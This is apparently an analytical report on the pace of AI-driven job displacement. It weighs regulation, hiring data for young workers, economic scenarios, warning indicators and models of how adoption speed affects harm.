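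Rules on data centres and chips limit how many AI workers can run. In November, Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that the United States had closed a loophole in its export controls that gave Chinese AI companies access to Nvidia chips. The delay from such a rule depends on how fast capacity is growing. A rule that halves a country's capacity sets it back one year if capacity doubles every year, or about five months if better software makes capacity grow fivefold a year.

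Rules on who may do a job can delay a single occupation for much longer. In October, Utah let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
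3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so doctors lose very little work for now. But the stages depend on the number of patients rather than on dates, so a popular service could reach the last stage within weeks. Persuading the state to allow other drugs and conditions will take longer, although Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

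Rules on layoffs apply last, after an employer has decided to cut jobs. The main US federal rule, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. That notice helps families plan, but it hardly changes a forecast measured in years. Countries that require severance pay or negotiations with staff can delay layoffs for longer by making them more expensive. None of these rules stops a firm from leaving posts empty when people retire or resign.

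### When developers hold back

Developers can also delay AI when no law requires it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model.

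*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Anthropic's release of two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. This may well reduce misuse, but it doesn't delay office automation, because an accounting firm can do without the restricted abilities.

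In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing a series of gradually better systems gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules. If a company kept its work secret until it had AGI, the public would have to adjust to everything at once. OpenAI also argued that starting sooner could slow the later change by leaving less of a hardware overhang.

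The argument for gradual deployment is partly right, since a voter or a minister learns more from using a system than from reading forecasts about it. But releases bring in revenue and investment that pay for the next model, so gradual deployment may make AGI arrive sooner. It also gives society time to adapt only if the steps are small and far enough apart. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law gains little from seeing a new model every few months.

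### The limits of delay

A country that restricts AI can protect nurses' jobs more easily than software testers' jobs. Hospitals need nurses on site, whereas a software company can buy testing from a foreign firm that uses AI. If the country banned the use of AI in software testing, its testers might still lose their jobs to that foreign firm, and the country would also lose the profits and tax revenue.

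Downloadable models weaken rules on releasing AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A US rule that kept American models off the market for a year would leave employers with a substitute almost as good, unless the rule also covered foreign downloads. Even then, nobody could recall the copies people had already made.

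Licensing rules don't have this problem, because they apply to the work, not the model. If a pharmacy may accept prescriptions only from doctors, it has to refuse one from an AI, whoever trained it.

A long delay creates a backlog of unused capability. Before 2020, Medicare paid for medical appointments by video only in limited circumstances, although video calling was already common. When the pandemic began, the US government relaxed the rules. Its health department counted about 840,000 such visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. Fear of infection explains part of the jump, but doctors could not have responded so fast if the technology had not already been available.

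The same could happen with jobs. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do the work of 2 million licensed professionals in the hypothetical country, and that employers would replace them over ten years if the law allowed it, at a rate of 200,000 a year. If the law forbids replacing them until 2040, employers may by then have cheap systems that other countries have tested for a decade. They might then replace all 2 million in only two years, or 1 million a year. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Utah's approach of loosening the rules in stages is one way to gain time without building up such a large backlog.

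### A date for each occupation

Since AI has to be able to do the work, have enough hardware, be legal to use and actually reach employers, the slowest of these four sets the date:

*T* = the latest of *C*, *H*, *P* and *A*

Here *C*, *H* and *P* are the years in which capability, hardware and permission would become sufficient for AI to do half of an occupation's current work. *A* is the year by which employers would have reorganised if nothing else delayed them. Employers can prepare while they wait for the other three conditions, so *T* is the earliest plausible date. If they start only when those conditions are met, the date is the latest of *C*, *H* and *P* plus the time employers take to adopt.

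If the hypothetical country resembles the United States, it has about 125,000 software testers, 2.4 million nurses and 1.3 million heavy lorry drivers. The dates below are guesses to illustrate the method, and an analyst would need to replace them with better estimates.

| | Software tester | Nurse | Lorry driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2027 | 2037 | 2029 |
| Hardware | Already sufficient | 2040 | 2035 |
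| Permission | Rarely needed | 2042 | 2032 |
| Adoption | 2030 (4 years) | 2038 (12 years) | 2032 (6 years) |
| Earliest date | 2030 | 2042 | 2035 |
| Date if adoption starts last | 2031 | 2054 | 2041 |

For the testers, adoption is the slowest condition to be met. Testing involves a lot of checkable work, which AI does best. Hardware is no obstacle, because 125,000 is less than 2% of the 7 million AI workers in Epoch AI's median estimate. Most testers need no licence, although makers of aircraft or medical devices may need a person to approve the results. Software companies still have to decide how far to trust the tests, though they are already among the heaviest users of AI.

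An estimate for nursing has to treat paperwork and physical care separately. AI could take over much of the paperwork soon, but in the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses used AI, and no worker used it to collect specimens from patients or assist with procedures. Automating physical care would require robots that are safe around frail people. If each robot replaced three and a half nurses, half of the country's nursing would take about 340,000 robots. The world installs more industrial robots than that each year, so factories might build enough of them within a few years of a good design. Regulatory approval would probably take longest, because regulators would want evidence from real patients and each stage of testing takes time.

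The survey also found no workers using generative AI for driving, but this isn't evidence about lorries, because self-driving software is a different technology. The company Aurora began hauling freight without drivers in Texas in 2025. Replacing the vehicles is the slow part. A lorry that needs no rest could do the work of about two drivers, so replacing half of the drivers would take 325,000 driverless lorries. If the country buys 150,000 heavy lorries a year, and driverless models make up 10% of sales in 2029 and gain ten percentage points each year, it would have enough in early 2035.

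A one-year pause on new models would not change any of the earliest dates in the table, because capability is not the slowest condition for any of these jobs. Approving robot nurses in 2035 instead of 2042 would bring the nurses' date forward by only two years, because the country would still be short of robots until 2040. Capability would become the limit if it arrived much later than assumed. For example, if robots could not do half of a nurse's work until 2050, approving them earlier would not change the nurses' date.

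Using a single date for each condition also makes the result look too early. If each of the four conditions has an independent 80% chance of being met by a given year, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The conditions are linked, since a very capable AI would help design robots and give regulators a reason to act, so the true chance is probably higher than 41%. Estimating a range for each condition and combining the ranges is still better than using single dates, because the latest of four uncertain dates tends to fall later than the latest of four best guesses.

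## Checking the estimates against labour-market data

If AI takes years to spread after it becomes capable, most of its effect on jobs is still to come. But office work should already show some effect, because AI is most capable there and few rules restrict its use. By December 2026, US data showed no mass job loss, but they did show weaker hiring of young people in occupations whose tasks AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of that weakness AI has caused.

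### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. (Brynjolfsson also helped organise the "We Must Act Now" statement.) They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided the ranking into fifths.

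Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the three economists see no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the other group's 110. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

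About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. If 8 million workers in the hypothetical country are aged 22 to 25, and 57% of them started in exposed occupations, as in the ADP data, those occupations would now employ about 4.1 million young people instead of 5.0 million. The shortfall is about 1% of the country's workforce, and many of the people affected would be studying or working elsewhere.

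How people use AI also seems to matter. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not where they mostly use it as an assistant. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where AI mostly assists. A general slump would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved in the decline.

The study has three main weaknesses, all of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss:

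- Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by 30. So 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier boom, although that reversal was complete by November 2022.
- Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves the gap between those two fifths, from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates. It could also mean that AI hurts them because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.
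- The Census Bureau's annual national survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but not on education, health and government. Young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar jobs elsewhere.

### Graduates and missing office jobs

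*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, studies new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. A 13% drop would be $6,500 a year on the hypothetical country's average salary.

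Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. This is compatible with computer science graduates earning less on average, because a graduate who ends up working in a shop lowers the average for graduates without changing programmers' pay.

Comparing majors makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in the industries that hire their graduates. The paper's headline figures also cover only the start of a career, so they don't show whether the graduates catch up later. Whether they do matters for the estimates of deaths, because people who started work during past recessions had higher mortality decades later.

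*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covers white-collar workers of all ages. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, it projects the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar jobs forward and compares the result with actual employment. The trend implies about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

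A trend line is a weak guide to what would have happened without AI. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, before most employers could have reorganised around it, so something else probably started the decline. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Their figures on job advertisements are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

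### Rival explanations

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for weak hiring of young people, while other critics blamed remote work or over-hiring by technology companies. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the timing fits the interest-rate explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the 18-point gap barely changed. Their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office work. But the gap kept growing as interest rates later stabilised and fell, which is evidence against rates being the main cause. The gap also remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so over-hiring in technology can't explain most of it.

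Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened a lot once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data and still found the link. Neither team has shown why the results differ between the data sets.

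Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo Global Management, attributes the problem to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which employers keep their staff but hire few new people. This hurts anyone who needs a first job. Graduates start work later than others, so if exposed occupations hire more graduates, the slowdown could hurt those occupations more at ages 22 to 25. But the same gap appears in occupations that few graduates enter.

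Graduates' advantage in the job market was also shrinking long before AI. All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, summarises research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland showing that unemployed graduates' chances of finding a job have been falling for decades. The unemployment gap between young college graduates and high school graduates is now the smallest since the late 1970s.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, but by less than the full 19%. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain since 2022. The 9-point estimate is reasonable for firms like ADP's clients, but the national survey suggests that the effect across the whole economy could be smaller.

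### Why the unemployment rate looks normal

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) describes McCrory's evidence in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, partly because there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task.

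A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in its *Economic Policy Framework* that entry-level workers in exposed occupations had seen weaker employment growth. Both statements can be true, because McCrory measured unemployment, and employers can cut jobs without making anyone unemployed.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims clerks and 100 of them leave each year. If it replaces only 40, it has 940 clerks a year later and has dismissed nobody. It doesn't have to give notice of layoffs, and no former clerk claims unemployment benefit because of the cuts. The 60 people it would have hired count as unemployed only if they are out of work and looking for a job. A graduate who works in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university without looking for work is outside the labour force. US statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so McCrory's comparison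 would probably miss graduates who have never had a job.

Employers could shrink for a long time by not replacing workers who retire. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so the hypothetical country's employers could cut 1.25 million of its 50 million office jobs every year without layoffs.

There may be some layoffs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separations, which include both dismissals and resignations, had fallen in exposed occupations. But they cite a California study of unemployment claims, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

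Official statistics are poorly suited to checking these estimates. The monthly US household survey records age and occupation, but it reaches too few people to track 22-year-old programmers reliably. The larger annual survey is published late, and the Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024, which makes job totals hard to compare across years. The monthly employer survey doesn't record workers' ages or occupations, and it leaves out freelancers, who were among the first to lose work to AI. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that standard data are poor at capturing jobs created by new technologies, so they could miss gains as well as losses.

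ADP's records fill part of this gap because they are monthly and detailed, but they include few firms with under ten employees. If AI lets small new companies hire people whom large ones no longer need, the records would mainly show the job losses.

### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg describes how Amodei's emphasis has changed since then. In May 2026, Amodei said that if AI did 90% of a job, people could do far more of the remaining 10%. By June, he was again warning that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

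The early end of that range has passed with unemployment still close to 4%, but the forecast period runs until May 2030. The employment gap for young workers widened by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and it would have to widen nearly twice as fast to reach 50%. Even this comparison favours Amodei's forecast, because it attributes the whole gap to AI and counts growth in other occupations as job loss.

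The data therefore don't support his forecast so far, but they don't rule it out. If AI is now improving faster, as METR's evidence suggests, a straight-line projection from the past year could be much too low.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones, McCrory and colleagues), which works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for US jobs. Its model divides workers into "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers) and everyone else. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, some cognitive workers have to find jobs in the other group, and unemployment rises if they lose their jobs faster than they find new ones.

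| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Time a displaced worker needs to find work in a new occupation | 3 months | About 6 months | About 13 months |
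| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0.5% lower | 3.9% lower | 21.5% lower |
| National output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. The 1.4% would have to grow about 21-fold to reach the extreme scenario's 30% by the start of 2030, compared with ninefold for the substantial scenario and threefold for the modest one.

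Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment, and it barely reaches the low end. It is well below Foster's 20%, although he uses a broader measure. In the hypothetical country, the extreme scenario would mean about 8 million more people out of work and, at the Pennsylvania rate, nearly 10,000 more deaths a year.

These figures aren't predictions, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities. "We have agency over which future is likely to materialize," McCrory says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible.

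The model also leaves out falling consumer demand, financial crises and capable robots, all of which could make the outcome worse. Without a fall in demand, it can't produce the spiral in the Citrini essay. In the model, displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new one, whereas Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced long-serving workers lost a quarter of their earnings for years.

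The harm could also appear as lower pay rather than unemployment. In the extreme scenario, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed if their wages fell very slowly. If wages adjusted at once, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. A low unemployment rate could therefore hide severe losses, which is a reason to track pay as well.

The three paths barely differ before the end of 2027. All three imply today's quiet labour market, so McCrory's evidence from July can't show which one the United States is on.

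### Five signs of a fast change

National unemployment is a late sign of a fast change. The indicators below are listed roughly in the order they would give warning. The thresholds are judgements based on the evidence above, and crossing any one of them would point to a change faster than the substantial scenario.

| Indicator for the United States | Latest reading | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours spent using generative AI | 6.3% (May 2026) | Above 13% by May 2027 |
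| Employment gap for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | 19% (June 2026) | Above 27% by June 2027 |
| The same gap for workers aged 35 to 49 | None | Above 6% |
| White-collar employment | Falling about 0.6% a year since April 2023 | Falling more than 2.5% in a year |
| Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations | About 3% (March 2026) | 6% |

The threshold for work hours comes from the growth rates in the scenarios. In the first year after mid-2026, the share of work done with AI grows by just over a third in the modest scenario, doubles in the substantial one and more than triples in the extreme one. The survey and the model measure AI use differently, so the growth in the survey's figure is a better guide than its level.

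If the gap for young workers reached 27%, it would have widened by eight points in a year, the pace needed to reach half by 2030. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates the ADP data on its *Canaries Dashboard*, so an analyst can check this indicator and the one for older workers without waiting for official surveys.

A gap among workers aged 35 to 49 would be more alarming, because it would suggest that employers no longer needed people they had already trained. The current estimates for this age group have a standard error of about three points, so a gap of more than six points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

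White-collar employment can fall by about 2.5% a year through retirement alone. A faster fall would mean that employers were also dismissing people or not replacing younger staff who left. Cognitive employment falls by about 1% a year in the substantial scenario and by more than 6% a year in the extreme one.

The unemployment threshold comes from a March paper in which Anthropic (2026) measured each occupation's exposure by combining what language models could do with how people were using Claude. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that if unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations doubled, as national unemployment did in the 2007–2009 recession, the rise from 3% to 6% would be clearly detectable.

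A recession unrelated to AI could push the last two indicators past their thresholds. To rule that out, an analyst should check employment and pay in occupations that AI barely affects, such as construction and care work. Many of these occupations would also lose jobs in a recession, but in all three of Anthropic's scenarios, employers outside cognitive work hire more people and pay them more.

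## Working out how the speed of deployment changes the harm

Two countries could automate the same work and suffer very different amounts of harm if one took fifteen years and the other took four. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati isolates the effect of speed with a model in which AI eventually automates 35% of work, however fast it is deployed. Employers have already automated a tenth of that work when the model starts, so in a hypothetical country of 100 million workers, AI has replaced 3.5 million and will eventually replace 35 million. The speed of deployment affects only how soon the other 31.5 million lose their jobs.

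### Fifteen years or four

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. If *a* is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, then

yearly growth in *a* = *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

The letter *κ* (kappa) sets the speed. When it is 0.3, adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90%. When it is 1, adoption takes 4.4 years. Job losses peak halfway up the curve, where *a* × (1 − *a*) equals a quarter:

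peak yearly displacement = eventual automated share × *κ* ÷ 4

On the slow path, that is 0.35 × 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 2.6% of the workforce. On the fast path, it is 8.75%.

Displaced workers then join a queue for retraining and new jobs. Adjustment capacity is the number of them that the country can return to work in a year. Levy Yeyati's main case sets it equal to the slow path's peak, which is 2.6 million people in the hypothetical country. US training records suggest that a worker who faces no crowding needs about nine and a half months. With *U* people in the queue and a capacity of *Z*, the number who return to work each year is

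*Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × *U*/*Z*))

If 1 million people are waiting, about 1 million return each year, so the average wait is a year. If 10 million are waiting, only 2.6 million return each year, so the average wait is almost four years.

The capacity figure of 2.6 million is the weakest number in the model, because Levy Yeyati assumes it and nobody has measured it. The main US federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, equivalent to about 22,000 in the hypothetical country. Most people find work without it, though. US employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year, equivalent to about 12 million in the hypothetical country, and most of them soon work again, so the capacity figure could be far too low. But many of them return to the same kind of job, which they couldn't do if AI had taken it over.

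### Who leaves for good

Workers in the model can leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because workers wait longer for a job and then earn less in it, since so many people reach those jobs at once.

Levy Yeyati used a January 2024 survey of displaced US workers to estimate how many would leave the labour force. The survey implies an exit rate of about 8%, ranging from 4% at ages 20 to 34 to 18% at ages 55 to 67. To estimate how strongly people respond to their prospects, Levy Yeyati used research on unemployment benefits, in which ten more weeks of benefits cut the monthly chance of a long-term unemployed person leaving the labour force from 9.3% to 8.8%.

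| Hypothetical country | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Time for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Workers displaced from now on | 31.5 million | 31.5 million |
| Peak displacement | 2.6 million a year | 8.75 million a year |
| Time until the peak | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Workers who leave the labour force for good | 2.5 million (8.0%) | 8.2 million (26.0%) |

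The fast path therefore adds 5.7 million persistent exits. Levy Yeyati adjusted the model to match the survey, so the 8.0% is an input and the 26.0% is the prediction. The survey recorded people's status at a single moment, so some of the people it counts as having left may have returned to work later.

The model doesn't cover deaths. At the Pennsylvania rate, both paths would eventually cause about 38,000 extra deaths a year, because both displace the same number of people. But if leaving the labour force doubled a displaced worker's extra risk, the additional exits on the fast path would cause about 6,800 more deaths a year. That estimate could be too high, because older workers are the most likely to leave, and job loss harmed them least in Pennsylvania.

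### Whether the faster path is worth it

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that if only market output counts, AI would have to raise output per worker by 12.0% once fully adopted for the fast path to be the better choice. The threshold falls to 7.2% if the calculation includes the value of free time to people who leave work, which he sets at 58% of the earnings they give up. The 58% comes from an experiment with job applicants, who may value free time differently from people who have lost a career.

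He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain. One, based on the hours that workers say AI saves them, is 1.4%. The other two, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the 9.4% estimate exceeds the 7.2% threshold, and none reaches 12.0%.

But those estimates aren't based on AI replacing a third of all work, so they may be much too low here. In the earlier layoff-trap example, AI that cost $15,000 a year replaced a worker who earned $50,000. Replacing 31.5 million workers at that price would save $1.1 trillion a year. If wages make up 60% of national output, as in the model, the saving is 13% of output. That passes both tests, provided displaced workers could eventually produce as much elsewhere.

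If AI cost more than about $31,000 per worker, the gain would fall below 7.2%. Fast deployment is therefore easiest to justify when AI is much cheaper than people, and hardest when it is "so-so technology" that is only slightly cheaper.

The thresholds also depend on how much work AI takes over. With the same capacity, the 7.2% threshold falls to 3.8% if AI automates a quarter of work and rises to 9.9% if it automates 45%. Changing the value of free time within a plausible range moves the threshold to between 6.1% and 9.5%. None of these figures gives extra weight to the people who lose their jobs, so an analyst who wants to give them extra weight should require a larger gain.

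Each layoff also slows the queue for everyone else. At the slow path's peak, one more displaced worker costs other workers 1.29 years of average earnings, or $64,500 in the hypothetical country. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years, or $23,000. Both costs are discounted to the start of the transition. Employers who lay people off don't pay this cost, just as they don't pay for the sales their rivals lose as a result.

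Some layoffs at the peak are still better for society than waiting. Postponing a layoff from the peak until five years later would save society about $64,500, counting the displaced worker's own losses. But an employer who saves $35,000 a year by using AI would lose about $118,000 by waiting, after the model's 4% yearly discount. Waiting would be better for society only if AI saved the employer less than about $19,000 a year.

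### Why the cost of speed rises and then falls

In the model, acceleration does more damage the fewer people a country can return to work, but only up to a point.

| Capacity in the hypothetical country | Gain needed, counting free time | Gain needed, counting only output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 million a year | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.6 million a year | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.3 million a year | 9.0% | 15.5% |
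| 660,000 a year | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 440,000 a year | 7.6% | 13.6% |

When capacity is large, even the fast path creates fairly short queues, so few workers give up at either speed. When capacity is moderate, the slow path is manageable but the fast one isn't, so going faster does a lot of extra harm. When capacity is very small, even the slow path makes many workers give up, which leaves fewer for the fast path to drive out.

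Total harm is much worse when capacity is low. The lower numbers at the bottom of the table measure only what speed adds to that harm, so they are not a reason for a government to hurry. With room for 1.3 million workers a year, 24.4% of displaced workers (7.7 million people) leave on the slow path and 45.3% (14.3 million) leave on the fast path. The slow-path total is almost as high as the fast-path total when capacity is twice as large.

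### Speed in models without a queue

Speed can hurt workers even if retraining is unlimited, because AI affects many similar jobs at once. A data analyst who loses work to AI may be qualified to become a researcher, but AI may be doing that job too. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) compares the gradual automation of US jobs since 1985 with a scenario in which AI reaches the same scale by 2030. Under gradual automation, job changes absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in demand, and lower relative pay absorbed the rest. In the AI scenario, job changes absorb less than a third at first and another third over the next two decades.

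Moving to a better job made up for about half of the wage losses under gradual automation, but makes up for only a third in the fast AI scenario. AI and older machines also differ in which occupations they affect, but that probably isn't why the AI scenario is worse. In Fan's long-run estimates, workers recover slightly more of their losses from AI than from earlier automation, because cognitive skills are easier to use in another job.

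*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) focuses on workers who can't borrow. Suppose a clerk loses a job paying $50,000, earns $35,000 for several years and then earns $45,000. The clerk would like to borrow against the later income, but banks are reluctant to lend to someone who has just lost a job. An extra dollar is therefore worth more to the clerk during the low-paid years than afterwards, and employers ignore this when they decide how fast to automate.

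In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the United States since 1980, the best policy is to tax automation at about 5% at first, somewhat more over the next decade, and nothing in the long run. The tax slows automation, so that half of it takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Their 2022 draft put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size. They also found larger gains when wages diverged faster than in the historical data, as they probably would with AI.

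*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) also recommends a temporary tax on automation, but finds that slower technological progress would leave people worse off. These conclusions are compatible because a small tax discourages only the least valuable uses of a technology, and the government can give the revenue back to households. Slower progress makes the technology less useful for everyone and raises no revenue.

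When the model is applied to the automation of routine US jobs after 1985, halving the pace of the technology's improvement reduces welfare by 0.42%, but the best tax turns a loss of 1 to 3% for displaced workers into a gain of up to 1%. Judged by these models, a government that wants to spread out layoffs should slow the rate at which AI replaces workers, but should not slow AI research unless it has another reason to.

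### What delay costs

On the slow path, the hypothetical country gives up about six years of the full gain from automation. At $1.1 trillion a year, that comes to $6.6 trillion before discounting, or $33,000 for each of its 200 million people.

Delay could also lead to more deaths if AI improves medicine. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or more than a million a month on average. If AI eventually prevented 1% of deaths in the hypothetical country, or 18,000 a year, and its medical uses spread at the same speed as office automation, the slow path would lead to about 108,000 more deaths than the fast path. At 6,800 deaths a year, the additional exits on the fast path would take about 16 years to cause that many deaths.

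This is a strong argument against delaying medical AI, but a weaker one against slowing AI in general. A country could let researchers use AI to design drugs while taxing its use in call centres. The tax might also slow drug research, since call centres help pay for the models that researchers use. But clinical trials often take years, so automating offices faster would not necessarily bring new treatments to patients sooner.

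Governments sometimes also have political reasons to move quickly. Lehr and Restrepo describe how Colombia planned in 1990 to lower its trade barriers gradually but did most of it within two years, because its leaders worried that opponents would block the later stages and that companies would not believe in a slow reform. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that this speed would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers could change industries each year, but the actual rate was about 3%. Their calculation assumes that a gradual reform would have survived, which Colombia's leaders doubted. The dispute over rapid privatisation after the Soviet collapse involved the same trade-off between easing the disruption and making sure the reform survived.

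Deploying AI slowly may also reduce harm from misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that if society learns about a technology's dangers over time, it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. A Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title (2023) praises the paper for laying out which assumptions a case for slowing AI would need.

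The assumption about learning is doubtful for the worst kinds of misuse. A bank that introduces AI one department at a time may learn a lot about fraud and errors but probably little about bioweapons. An attacker needs access to only one capable model, so slowing AI's spread through ordinary businesses does little to stop an attack. Estimates of the benefits of slower office automation should not include a large reduction in catastrophic misuse.

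### When slow change also hurts

British industrialisation took generations, yet it still brought the Engels' pause, when wages stagnated while output per worker grew. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, dates the stagnation to 1770–1840, longer than a working life. His earlier paper, *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income during the British Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker rose by 37% from 1800 to 1840 and the profit rate doubled. Productivity grew by only about 0.8% a year, far slower than in most AI forecasts, but wages still did not keep up. According to Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), they began to grow in line with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

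In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) disagrees about the cause. Using newer data, he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages grew about as fast as productivity relative to the prices of what workers produced, but more slowly relative to the prices of what they bought, so a weaver's pay could buy more cloth without buying much more bread.

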